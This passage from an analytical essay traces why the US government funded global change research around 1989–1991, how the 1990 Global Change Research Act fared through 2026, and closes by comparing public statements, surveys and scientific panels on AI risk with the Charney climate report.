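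Research on human interactions received 1.5% of the budget, less than its importance might suggest. One reason was that some plans were not yet far enough along for agencies to consider, a problem the committee also noted in other fields. Social scientists had no equivalent of the Earth Observing System, which NASA had been designing for most of a decade.

The 1991 request for human interactions was $15.0 million, and the enacted figure was $28.3 million. The whole request had come from NSF and the Departments of Energy, the Interior and Agriculture, but those four ended up with $9.3 million. NASA and the EPA had requested nothing, yet the committee later recorded $10.2 million for NASA and $8.3 million for the EPA. NASA planned to spend only $1.8 million the following year, so its figure looks like another reclassification. The agencies' figures suggest that the higher total does not mean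 Congress was more generous than the President.

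## Whether the reports caused the money

The budget tables show who received the money, but not why the government decided to spend it. Premise 5 is that expert reports, rather than something else, persuaded it to. The documents in which officials requested the money are the natural place to start.

### The reasons officials gave

The Committee on Earth Sciences opened its January 1989 strategy with recent events. It wrote that the Antarctic ozone hole and the 1988 drought had "led to calls for fundamental change" in economic and social policy. It also cited the cost of the 1982–83 El Niño. In the summary, it said global warming had "received much public attention this past year".

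The committee said little about the warming itself. It said that carbon dioxide had risen by 25% in two centuries, partly because of energy use and deforestation, and that scientists believed the gas contributed more to global warming than any other. But it added that the planet had warmed before industry existed, and it called both the potential for future warming and the human share "still poorly known". Members of Congress who read this explanation would not have learned from it that scientists had estimated climate sensitivity.

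The committee also listed recent studies it was building on: the two 1986 research plans, from the National Academy of Sciences and NASA's Earth System Sciences Committee, and the plan of action for the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme. Charney's report, the 1982 review and *Changing Climate* are not on the list. Their absence is weaker evidence against their influence than it may seem, because the committee offered the list as examples of work on the Earth as a single system, and Charney's panel had asked a much narrower question. The full plan that the Committee on Earth Sciences published in July 1989 runs to 197 pages and had far more room for citations, so it may cite reports that the strategy's list omits.

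The same reports are missing from a second list of the documents behind the programme, which a National Academies panel gave in its 1990 review. That list began with Goody's 1982 workshop and the 1983 workshop at Woods Hole, followed by the research plans that NASA and the Academy had published since. The Academy had published all three carbon dioxide reports itself, so its reviewers could easily have mentioned them. The National Academies did not include the work of Charney's and Revelle's panels in the programme's "intellectual crucible" until the 1999 history.

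When the Committee on Earth Sciences asked for more than a billion dollars in early 1990, its new reasons included the suffering that the climate of recent decades had caused in the Sahel, the "very recent" discovery that chlorofluorocarbons were behind the ozone hole, and the "current debate over humanity's role in the greenhouse effect". The committee treated ozone loss as proof that people were changing the Earth, but it still treated greenhouse warming as an open question. One task of the programme was to find out whether anyone had detected such warming.

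Officials who want research money have a reason to emphasize what is not yet known. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Begin Study of Future of Planet Earth* reported that Dallas Peck, at the news conference launching the research plan, called global change a large and complex problem that was still not well understood. The article added that some scientists disputed the greenhouse effect and that evidence was lacking on both sides.

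The budget documents show what officials thought would persuade Congress, which may differ from what had persuaded the officials themselves. The Charney panel's confidence that the warming would matter was of little use in a request for research, while its doubts about clouds matched the programme's top priority. An official convinced by the report might therefore have left its main finding out of the request.

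### What the IPCC could have justified

The dates are more decisive for the IPCC, because its first assessment came after the budget requests. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 under the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin. Its three working groups, on the science, the effects on the environment and society, and the possible responses, completed the first assessment in August 1990. By then President Reagan's request for fiscal 1990 was nineteen months old, and Congress had been considering President Bush's request for fiscal 1991 for about half a year.

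In early 1990 the Committee on Earth Sciences wrote that work on climate projections for the next ten to twenty years was "beginning with the science assessment of the IPCC". The completed assessment therefore cannot have justified either request. American scientists were helping to write it, so some officials may have had an idea of what it would conclude.

The prospect of an assessment could have mattered more. President Bush wanted a framework convention on climate change, and a government that expects to negotiate has reason to want its own research. D. Allan Bromley's letter introducing the 1991 budget presented the research programme and the convention as parts of one approach.

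The finished assessment also came in time for later decisions. Congress had not completed its fiscal 1991 appropriations, the Global Change Research Act was three months away, and agencies were preparing their fiscal 1992 requests. The assessment may have kept Congress from cutting the request more deeply, but it did not persuade Congress to appropriate more than was requested.

The IPCC's scientists reported in 1990 that the warming so far was broadly what the models predicted, but also no larger than natural variation could produce. They thought observations were unlikely to show the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. A government that wanted proof from the temperature record would probably have had to wait until at least 2000.

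### The ozone hole and the summer of 1988

The case that ozone influenced the first budgets is stronger than the case that the IPCC did. NASA was already planning its research flights into the ozone hole when William Graham signed the charter of the Committee on Earth Sciences. In its first strategy, the committee used the hole, along with a rapid increase in methane, as an example of the surprises that observation can reveal. This was a direct argument for satellites and other monitoring.

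Ozone also gave officials a recent example of research that had proved useful. In the early 1970s, plans for a fleet of supersonic airliners had led to a large American research programme on the stratosphere. The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina then found that chlorofluorocarbons were a much greater threat to the ozone layer than aircraft. The National Academies credit decades of observation and research for how quickly scientists explained the ozone hole and governments acted on it through the Montreal Protocol. In its 1991 budget document, the Committee on Earth Sciences offered Congress regular assessments of global change like those scientists had already produced for ozone.

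But the first budget was not mainly for ozone research. The committee classed NASA's upper-atmosphere research as a contributing programme and left it out of the total. The ozone hole was more useful as an argument for monitoring the whole planet.

The drought brought the greenhouse effect much more public attention. On 23 June 1988 James Hansen told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that global warming was now large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect with a high degree of confidence. Charney's panel had estimated the warming before anyone could detect it. Many climate scientists thought Hansen was going too far, and the IPCC was more cautious two years later.

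The 1979 estimate had never attracted as much public attention as climate change did during a hot summer with failing crops, when a scientist said the change was already visible. This matters for anyone who wants to use climate as a precedent for latent harms.

The drought came too late to explain why the programme began. In *Testimony of Dr. Jack D. Fellows* (2007), Fellows told a House subcommittee that the programme "actually began in early 1987" with informal budget crosscuts at OMB, where he then worked. A Senate committee held a hearing on "Global Environmental Change Research" on 16 July 1987, which Pielke's *Usable information for policy* (1995) lists among its sources. Congress had already called for an International Year of the Greenhouse Effect. These events came about a year or more before the drought made headlines.

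The drought is a more plausible explanation for the increase in money. OMB had warned the agencies at Tony Calio's meeting to expect nothing new, yet in January 1989 the President asked for 42% more. In between, NASA confirmed the cause of the ozone hole, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, Peck replaced Calio, the drought struck and Hansen testified. These events came too close together to separate their effects by date alone, but none of them was a new estimate of climate sensitivity.

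### Agencies, budget officials and politicians

NASA, NOAA and NSF had their own reasons to want a programme. Butler remembers those three agencies and the US Geological Survey coming together when Bretherton's committee began in 1983, two years before the report of the ozone hole. The committee called the study of global change a new human need, and NASA published its view that observation from space was the most likely way to advance the subject quickly.

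NASA's earth science division later reported that it had made "a substantial contribution" to the July 1989 research plan. NASA counted the plan among the year's milestones, along with President Bush's endorsement of Mission to Planet Earth, the agency's programme for observing the Earth from space. NASA had therefore helped write the government's case for its own satellites. This is normal in Washington, because the people who know most about a project often work for the agency that wants it, but it makes the plan poor evidence of what independent scientists would have chosen.

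NASA's ambitions explain the second budget better than the first. In January 1989 the Earth Observing System was only "under consideration" as a new project, and NASA was requesting less money for focused research than four other agencies. A year later the committee called the system the centrepiece of an international satellite programme. Agencies want more money every year, so ambition alone cannot explain why they got it when they did.

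Part of the first increase came from a broader plan to expand NSF's research funding. NSF requested $14.3 million more for fiscal 1990, a quarter of the programme's total increase and the largest increase for any agency. The Committee on Earth Sciences attributed this to a commitment by the administration and Congress to double NSF's support for university research within five years. NSF still had to choose global change over other subjects, but its budget was due to grow regardless of concern about the climate.

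OMB wanted to control money that the government was already spending. According to Fellows, it found more than a billion dollars' worth of agency programmes related to global change in its crosscuts of early 1987. Broadly defined, a billion-dollar effort therefore existed before the joint budget. The White House science office and OMB then led the coordination of these programmes, and Fellows, while still a budget official at OMB, co-wrote the first *Our Changing Planet*, which set out the scientific strategy.

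His testimony needs some caution because he was speaking twenty years later, as an executive of a university consortium that had contributed to the programme from early on. But the official worries about value for money in *This far and no further* fit his account. They are a much better explanation of why the government wanted a joint budget than of why that budget grew. OMB may have been more willing to pay for research that it could see and supervise, though this is only an inference.

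The widest account of the politics comes from Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote his doctoral thesis on the 1990 Act and summarised his view in The Honest Broker's *Trump Comes for Climate Research* (2025). He describes several groups that could support the same programme:

- Scientists in government and universities expected more funding.
- OMB expected better control over a fast-growing set of budgets.
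- Democrats hoped that research would stimulate action on climate.
- Republicans saw research as a substitute for other action.
- Congress as a whole liked the promise of information that policymakers could use.
- President Bush wanted to bring the "White House effect" to bear on the greenhouse effect, as he had promised in his 1988 campaign.

This explains how a Democratic Congress could pass the Act unanimously and a Republican president sign it. Documents from the time provide some evidence of the Republican motive. The Committee on Earth Sciences wrote in early 1990 that the "formidable costs" of responding to environmental change required decisions based on adequate knowledge. In January 1990 the General Accounting Office, which investigates the executive branch for Congress, titled a report on global warming "Administration Approach Cautious Pending Validation of Threat".

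People could also support the programme without accepting that warming was dangerous. S. Fred Singer, later one of the best-known critics of the case for human-caused warming, represented the Department of Transportation on the committee. In 1983 the NRC's experts had jointly asked for research while disagreeing about the danger, and politicians seem to have done the same.

Pielke's account doesn't fully explain the money. It concerns the Act, which Congress passed after the President had made the first two budget requests. It also relies on a list of groups that stood to gain, which is weaker evidence than a record of what each group said in private. A politician who wanted to postpone regulation could have called for better knowledge in the same words as one who was honestly unsure about the science. Pielke also doesn't explain why global change research was proposed in the first place,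 only why so many people then accepted it.

### Ten years with the same estimate

Charney's range for climate sensitivity had not changed when the coordinated budget appeared almost ten years later. If anything, *Changing Climate* had made official opinion slightly more relaxed. An unchanged estimate cannot by itself explain why the government acted at the end of the decade rather than at the beginning.

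The Department of Energy's research programme on carbon dioxide was older than Charney's report. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 1970s* describes the programme's rise and fall in an account covering 1975 to 1981. The department published *A Comprehensive Plan for Carbon Dioxide Effects Research and Assessment* in August 1980, with a first part on the carbon cycle and the gas's effects on climate. So about a year after Charney's report, the government had a reputable estimate, a dedicated programme and a plan for spending the money, but the report did not prevent the programme's decline.

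Several other things had changed by January 1989.

| | 1980 | January 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| Antarctic ozone | Nobody had reported the large losses | Scientists had found the losses and their cause |
| Subject of the main research plans | Carbon dioxide and climate | The whole Earth, including its climate |
| NASA's Earth Observing System | Planning had not begun | NASA had a detailed proposal |
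| Budget requests | Agencies made them separately | Seven agencies made them together, with OMB on the planning committee |
| Events in the news | Energy shortages and inflation | Drought, ozone loss and Hansen's testimony |

The Committee on Earth Sciences wrote that its goal had become achievable because the science had matured, satellites and supercomputers would be ready in the 1990s, and the necessary national and international organisations were largely in place. It did not mention a greater danger. Organisation had been an obstacle before. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, climate scientists had earlier been "too few and disorganized" to push through a unified national programme, and their budgets, split among agencies, would rise for a few years and then stagnate.

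The scientific case for concern did strengthen somewhat between 1979 and 1989. Measurements showed that methane, another greenhouse gas, was increasing quickly. More methane does not change climate sensitivity, but it makes a given amount of warming arrive sooner. An official could therefore reasonably have worried more in 1989 than in 1979 while accepting the same estimate of warming from doubled carbon dioxide.

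The budget requests gave the Department of Energy smaller percentage increases than the programme as a whole. Its work had the closest connection to the carbon dioxide reports, so it might have grown fastest if those reports had driven the increases. The department's focused budget was to rise by 35% in the 1990 request, against 42% for the whole programme, and by 32% in the 1991 request, against 57%. Research on climate and water was to rise by 56% and 58%. Climate was therefore a favoured subject, but a disproportionate share of the new money was for agencies other than the one that had specialised in carbon dioxide.

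A ten-year gap does not rule out slow influence. Reports can shape what scientists study and what officials come to see as normal, and those people may take years to reach positions where they can act. Richard Goody connects the report to the programme, since he sat on Charney's panel and then led the 1982 workshop, but he was already an eminent atmospheric scientist and might have led the workshop anyway. If the reports worked this way, their authors could not have predicted when the money would come.

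### Cause, background or justification

The reports were probably not the immediate cause of the budget. The carbon dioxide estimate was old, its conclusions hardly appeared in the first strategy, and the one large programme already devoted to the subject shrank soon after Charney's panel reported. OMB started its crosscuts because agencies were already spending the money. Ozone and the drought can explain why officials who refused new funds in 1987 requested them less than two years later.

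It is also hard to argue that officials merely used the carbon dioxide reports to justify a decision they had made for other reasons, because they did not quote them. Charney's report would have lent authority to such a decision, since it had a famous chairman, a simple number and the Academy's name on the cover. The research plans of 1986 fit this explanation better, because agencies had helped to produce them and then cited them in support of agency budgets.

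The reports are best read as background to the funding. The severe droughts of the 1930s did not lead the United States to start a programme of carbon dioxide research. By 1988, a decade of assessments had made it respectable to connect a hot, dry summer with the greenhouse effect, even though a single drought could not prove the connection. The committee's offhand statement that scientists believed carbon dioxide was the main contributor to global warming also fits this reading, since people rarely cite a source for what they take to be common knowledge.

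The ozone hole, NASA's plans and OMB's wish for order might have led to a programme for monitoring the Earth even if nobody had estimated the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, but it would have had much less reason to put clouds first. The reports therefore seem to have influenced the purpose of the money more than its timing or amount.

The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* (2000) says it is hard to name any single event that led to the American research programme, and points instead to "a long succession of events". That is sensible, but it doesn't show which of those events changed OMB's mind. The most useful evidence would be OMB's replies to the agencies in the autumn of 1988, when its examiners decided how much of the proposed increase to allow. If those replies relied on Charney's range or on *Changing Climate*, the case for premise 5 would be much stronger than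 the published documents make it.

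## Usable information, and the charge that research replaced action

The Global Change Research Act of November 1990 gave an existing programme the legal purpose of helping people to understand, assess, predict and respond to global change. Premise 6, that the research served this purpose, holds well for understanding and prediction, but much less well for helping people respond. Some critics also argue that the research gave politicians a reason not to respond at all.

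### What the Act asked for

The bill reached the Senate in January 1989. Pielke's *Usable information for policy* cites a Senate hearing on it that February and a House hearing in July. Congress passed the bill more than a year after the House hearing.

Congress defined global change as changes in the environment that "may alter the capacity of the Earth to sustain life", including changes in climate, land productivity, water, the chemistry of the air and ecosystems. The definition covered natural changes as well as man-made ones, and did not require anyone to have observed harm. Congress knowingly created a permanent programme partly to address a latent harm. In the findings at the start of the Act, which the National Academies reprint, it stated as fact that chlorofluorocarbons and similar substances were rapidly weakening the ozone layer, but wrote only that human activity "may lead to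 significant global warming".

In the Act's findings, Congress wrote that effective policies on global change would depend on "greatly improved scientific understanding". Anyone who wanted to delay action could quote that sentence. Congress seems to have foreseen this, because Section 108(c) provides that nothing in the Act's title on the research programme may preclude or delay federal action on ozone depletion or climate change. An agency's opponents therefore could not argue in court that the Act required the agency to wait for the research, though they could still argue in Congress that waiting was wise.

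The research plan had to set priorities for ten years, describe the work and each agency's role, and estimate the cost as far as practical. It had to cover five kinds of research: global measurements, records of changes as they happen, evidence of earlier changes, predictions, and studies of the physical, chemical, biological and social processes involved. The separate assessment had to analyse the effects on farming, energy, water, transport, health and other areas, and project trends over the next 25 to 100 years.

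The Act's section on the plan required priorities that would provide "usable information" as a basis for policy decisions. The same section calls for data "readily usable by policymakers" trying to prevent, mitigate or adapt to global change. The committee also had to consult actual and potential users. But the Act does not define "usable" or provide a test for it. *Defining "usable" science* (2007), a talk at a meteorological conference, points out that this left the programme's managers to interpret the word themselves.

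Other parts of the Act made a scientific interpretation likely. The National Research Council had to evaluate the plan's scientific content, but nobody had to evaluate whether the results were useful. The committee's chairman had to know how to run research programmes and come from an agency that contributed substantially to the global change programme. None of the five required kinds of research involved comparing possible responses. A manager could therefore satisfy most of the Act by funding and publishing good science.

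Good science may still be of little use to someone making a decision. A water manager considering a larger reservoir can do little with a global average such as Charney's 3°C. She needs to know how the river might change, how likely that is, and perhaps what other towns did and whether it worked. Better climate models can eventually help her anticipate changes in the river, but they don't provide information about other towns' experiences.

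### Too little for the people making decisions

Pielke examined the programme's first years and found that it had not produced the usable information the law required. *Usable information for policy* attributes the failure to a breakdown in the legislative process, the participants' perspectives, and the structure of American science policy since the Second World War, under which the government pays scientists to pursue basic research and expects practical benefits to follow. The first cause is visible in the Act, in which Congress required usable information without describing it or appointing anyone to check for it.

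Pielke adds that the government replaced the committee in 1994 partly because of this failure. The Congressional Research Service describes the replacement as part of President Clinton's wider reorganisation of science and technology, which might have ended the committee however well it had performed. The replacement is therefore weak evidence that the committee failed. The committee had not ignored the problem, since Pielke's own sources include the 1991 terms of reference for its working group on mitigation and adaptation, and a 1992 research programme on the economics of global change.

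Other reviewers, however, reached similar conclusions. In 1993 *Preparing for an Uncertain Climate*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the programme concentrated on observing and predicting climate change, did too little work on how people and ecosystems might adapt, and had no proper way of combining the results for policymakers. In 2007 the National Research Council reviewed the programme again, by then called the Climate Change Science Program, and found that understanding of the climate system was progressing well, but that the use of this knowledge to support decisions and manage risks was progressing slowly.

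In 2016 the National Academies still judged the agencies' research insufficient for the country's needs, "particularly to support decision makers". The academies had helped design the programme and had little reason to exaggerate its faults. Árvai made a similar complaint in 2026 in *The National Climate Assessment is broken*, writing that communities and businesses need information they can act on, with examples of what has worked and failed elsewhere.

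The programme's defenders can point to a great deal of successful science. In 2017 the National Academies credited it with long satellite records, much better models of the Earth and a large part in attributing recent warming to people. The academies have a standing committee that advises the programme, so they were not disinterested, but scientists' progress is easy to confirm. In January 1989 the White House considered the human share of global change undefined. In 2017 the programme's fourth assessment identified human activity as the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. Other countries also paid for research, so the programme cannot take all the credit.

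Attribution was also usable information for at least one decision, because a government deciding whether to limit carbon dioxide needs to know whether carbon dioxide is causing the warming. The critics' case is much stronger for the many smaller decisions about reservoirs, crops and sea walls, where the local effect matters more than the cause.

Spending has shifted somewhat towards agencies that deal with such decisions. The table uses the Congressional Research Service's figures, in millions of 2023 dollars, and combines the figures for four departments.

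| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 763 | 1,589 | 1,350 | 1,597 | 1,774 |
| Commerce (mostly NOAA), Agriculture, Interior, and Health and Human Services | 81 | 256 | 648 | 506 | 1,225 |
| EPA | 20 | 28 | 25 | 20 | 21 |
| Whole programme | 1,028 | 2,291 | 2,668 | 2,677 | 4,247 |

The four departments' share rose from 8% to 29%, while NASA's fell from 74% to 42%. The EPA, which regulates greenhouse gases, spent almost the same amount in 2023 as in 1990. But some of the change probably comes from relabelling existing spending. The total rose by $976 million between fiscal 2020 and 2021, and NSF's figure alone rose from $267 million to $709 million. NSF is unlikely to have found so much new money for one subject in a single year.

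### Whether the research delayed action

Pielke and Daniel Sarewitz went further in early 2003, arguing in *Wanted*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, that the programme had failed to help policymakers and might also have impeded effective policy. The United States had spent more than $20 billion on the programme over 13 years, or about $1.5 billion a year. Senator Al Gore had justified the research in 1989 as a way to remove uncertainty and build a political consensus, but Pielke and Sarewitz thought the politics had since become more intractable.

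Their explanation starts with the coalition behind the programme. In the late 1980s, politicians found that they could get through the fight over climate by agreeing that science would settle it later. In the essay's words, "For politicians, research itself served as action." The research gave both sides the help they had hoped for, with strong evidence of warming for supporters of cutting emissions and enough surprises and complications for opponents to keep arguing. About half of the money went to equipment in space, which created a group of people with an interest in continuing the programme and a stream of data that called for more research of the same kind.

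Pielke and Sarewitz also rejected the theory Congress wrote into the Act. Governments make decisions about the economy, foreign policy and national security without waiting for uncertainty to shrink, and they saw no reason to treat climate differently. They compared the programme to a medical agency that tried to predict more accurately when people would die instead of helping them to live longer. They wanted more research on clean energy and on reducing society's vulnerability to the weather, and they wanted farmers, emergency managers and city planners to help set the agenda. They also thought scientists who already considered the evidence sufficient for action could refuse money offered on the condition that action wait.

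Pielke and Sarewitz agreed that climate science was good enough to justify action, and they supported a well-funded programme of basic research, but they objected to the promise that came with it.

Their account of the incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show that the United States would have acted sooner without the programme. They mention that spending on energy research had fallen by almost two-thirds since the late 1970s. That fits the idea that global change research crowded out energy research, but the fall began about ten years before the first global change budget, so the programme cannot have caused all of it.

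Delay had other plausible causes. Cutting emissions is expensive for industries and voters who can organise against it, and most of the benefits go to people in other countries or not yet born. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. A senator could hold both objections while fully accepting the science. President George W. Bush gave the same two reasons when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol in a letter to four senators in March 2001. In the same letter he opposed limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, and on that point he mentioned "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". So uncertainty was one argument for waiting, but Bush did not need it to reject the treaty.

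Politicians could also have asked for more study of ozone, but governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons before scientists had finished explaining the Antarctic hole. Research does not automatically delay action, though it may do so where action is costly and many people want a respectable reason to put it off.

Several kinds of evidence could show whether the research produced the delay or only accompanied it:

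- **Private records.** Letters or minutes might show that officials were ready to limit emissions and accepted the research programme instead. This would be the best evidence for the charge. Public calls for better knowledge show much less, since a politician who had already decided against limits would make them too.
- **Changes of mind.** If uncertainty was really holding people back, some of them should have supported action once scientists had attributed the warming. If they moved on to arguments about cost or China, uncertainty was probably not the main obstacle.
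- **Other countries.** Governments with small research programmes should have acted sooner than similar governments with large ones. The comparison would have to allow for differences such as how much coal and oil each country produces.

The 1997 vote is mild evidence against the charge on the second test, because the IPCC had already found a discernible human influence on the climate and the senators' objections were about cost and fairness. The programme may still have made waiting more respectable in its first few years, but there is much less reason to blame it for the decades of delay that followed.

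### How the legal mandate has held up

Administrations began missing the Act's deadlines almost at once. The Act required an assessment at least every four years, which would have meant eight by the end of 2022. The Congressional Research Service lists five, published in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2017–18 and 2023. The first took ten years and the second another nine. The mandate was enforceable in court. After a lawsuit over the second delay, a federal court in California ruled in 2007 that the government had violated the Act and ordered it to comply.

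The programme survived several changes of name and leadership. Its executive director, Mike Kuperberg, left the post in November 2020 and returned the following May (White House, *The Biden Administration Announces Return of Dr. Mike Kuperberg*, 2021). Adjusted for inflation, reported spending was almost the same in 2020 as in 2010, even though the first Trump administration had criticised the programme's assessments. Some members of Congress have tried to restrict its funds and others to widen its work, but the Act is still in force.

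The closure of April 2025 showed that the administration could disable the whole programme's coordination by stopping work under one contract, without asking Congress to change the law. The Congressional Research Service reports that in August 2022 the coordination office had 25 contractor staff and three employees on loan from agencies. Its budget in fiscal 2020 was $8.1 million, about 0.3% of the research spending it coordinated. NASA managed the contract with a consulting firm, ICF International. S&P Global (2026) puts the firm's contract to coordinate the sixth assessment at $33.9 million and reports that the administration issued a stop-work order.

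The past assessments then became harder to find. The programme's website was offline by the start of July 2025, and NASA declined to publish the assessments, saying it had "no legal obligation" to do so, according to *NASA won't publish key climate change report online*. The Act gives NASA's position some support. Its title on the programme requires officials to send each assessment to the President and Congress and to make research findings available to federal agencies, but it does not require anyone to keep the assessments on a public website.

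A law still gave more protection than an executive order. In 2022 President Biden ordered the programme to prepare a National Nature Assessment, a report on the condition of the country's lands, waters and wildlife. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the legal duty, and work on the assessment reportedly stopped. The climate assessment was required by law, so he could not revoke that duty in the same way. When the White House confirmed in July 2026 that it would restore the programme, a spokesperson told S&P Global that the administration wanted to ensure it "fulfills its legal mandate".

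That promise is broad enough that people who disagree completely about the climate can appeal to the same Act. The Climate Working Group's draft *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment* argues that the 2023 assessment fails to meet the Act's requirements and that the government must replace it.

On 25 August 2026 the restored programme and the OSTP proposed to amend the 2023 assessment instead. The amendment would tell federal agencies not to treat the assessment's highest-emission scenarios as expected or likely. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*, the proposal followed a statement by UN scientists that a worst-case scenario was no longer plausible. Kopp agrees that the highest scenario is unlikely, citing projections that put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at about 0.5%. But he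 points out that the 2023 assessment already labels it "Very High", and that planners routinely prepare for floods and financial crises they do not expect. He adds that the lowest scenario is even less likely, yet the amendment has no warning about it. *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) also notes this omission.

The procedure was very different from the one that had produced the assessment. The public had 15 days to comment on changes to a document of about 2,000 pages. The California Attorney General complains in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026) that the proposal does not identify who wrote or reviewed it, and does not appear to have been peer reviewed. Kuperberg and other former leaders say in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders*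 (2026) that large teams of outside and government experts wrote all five assessments, with repeated rounds of public review.

Most of those safeguards were customs. The Act's section on the assessment specifies its subjects, deadline and recipients, but not who should write it or whether independent scientists should review it. Other laws on the quality of government information still apply, but Congress protected the assessment's existence much better than its quality.

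The dispute over the programme's director also depends on how the Act applies to a post that developed later and is not named in it. In September 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked the OSTP to remove Matthew Wielicki from the post. In her letter, quoted in the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Removal of Wielicki as Leader of Climate* (2026), she argues that the law requires the programme's members to be permanent employees of certain agencies, which he is not. The Act applies that requirement to the committee's executive secretary, so her argument seems to depend on whether he is doing that job.

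What happened to the research money is even less clear. Closing the coordination office did not by itself end any research, since the agencies have their own appropriations. President Trump's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut NASA's science funding by 47%, but Congress can ignore such requests, as it did for NSF. The Act requires every President's budget to come with an account of the programme's spending, known as the crosscut, but in July 2025 the Congressional Research Service still had none later than fiscal 2023. Without newer figures, nobody can use the crosscut to measure how the closure affected the research.

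The sixth assessment is due in 2027. A 2024 Federal Register notice projected its release between late 2027 and early 2028, so the assessment might have been slightly late even if work had continued. The work was still halted in July 2026. Jesse Keenan of Tulane University, who had been writing one of its chapters, told S&P Global that restarting would need technical support and "a real commitment".

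## What AI experts have stated about risk, compared with the Charney report

AI researchers have issued many public warnings, but none includes an estimate like Charney's. His panel began with a well-measured cause, worked out its effect in steps a reader could check, and gave a range. AI researchers can measure how quickly the systems improve and have recorded serious failures, but they have no tested way to estimate from either how much harm might follow.

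Premise 1, that experts can defensibly estimate a harm nobody has observed, is therefore much weaker for AI than for climate. But experts widely agree that the risks deserve research, and they have turned several of their worries into fundable questions.

### Statements and surveys

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known statement on 30 May 2023. In one sentence, its signatories called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to open up discussion and show how many experts took the gravest risks seriously. One sentence was enough for that, but it gave no supporting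 evidence, so readers can check only who signed it.

Signatories of later statements have asked for more specific action. More than 850 public figures called for a slowdown in work on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability (Digital Watch, *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*). In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could reshape the world economy (Sunil, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*). They also wanted more research on the likely effects (凤凰网科技, 2026, *诺奖得主等200多位专家发声明*, a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg).

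Two weeks later, employees of the companies that build the most advanced models published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing that progress. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 in September. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

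AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers several times, asking them for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people, and half of those who answered gave a probability of 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%, and says that a larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of 4%.

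A 15% response rate still leaves the result quite uncertain. If half of the respondents gave 5% or more, they made up about 7.5% of everyone invited. Nobody knows what the other 85% would have answered, so the true share could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. AI Impacts took steps to make its respondents representative, which makes the extremes unlikely, but the error could still be sizeable.

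The wording of the question also matters. In the 2022 survey, according to Fortune, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similar outcome from AI in general, and 10% when the question mentioned humanity losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the more specific question should have produced the lower figure. Chance could explain some of the gap if different people answered the two questions. Even so, an estimate that can double with a more vivid description of the danger is a poor basis for arguing about whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

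Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, asked researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk, although a larger group worried about controlling advanced systems. This does not contradict the AI Impacts result, because the 3% is a share of researchers and the 5% is a probability. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about current misuse.

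### Assessments and research agendas

The governments that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, England, in 2023 commissioned a regular scientific assessment, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging and how well existing safeguards work (PR Newswire, 2026). Like Charney's panel, the experts made no policy recommendations (Inside Privacy), but their question was far broader than his.

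The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve until February 2029 and must report every year, according to Minkara. Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) that the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In 1979, by contrast, the White House had asked for Charney's assessment.

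The panel published its first findings, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), less than five months after its members took office. It warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not say how likely they were. Its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. Under the report's disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point, much as the members of the *Changing Climate* committee in 1983 vouched only for their general findings. A full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

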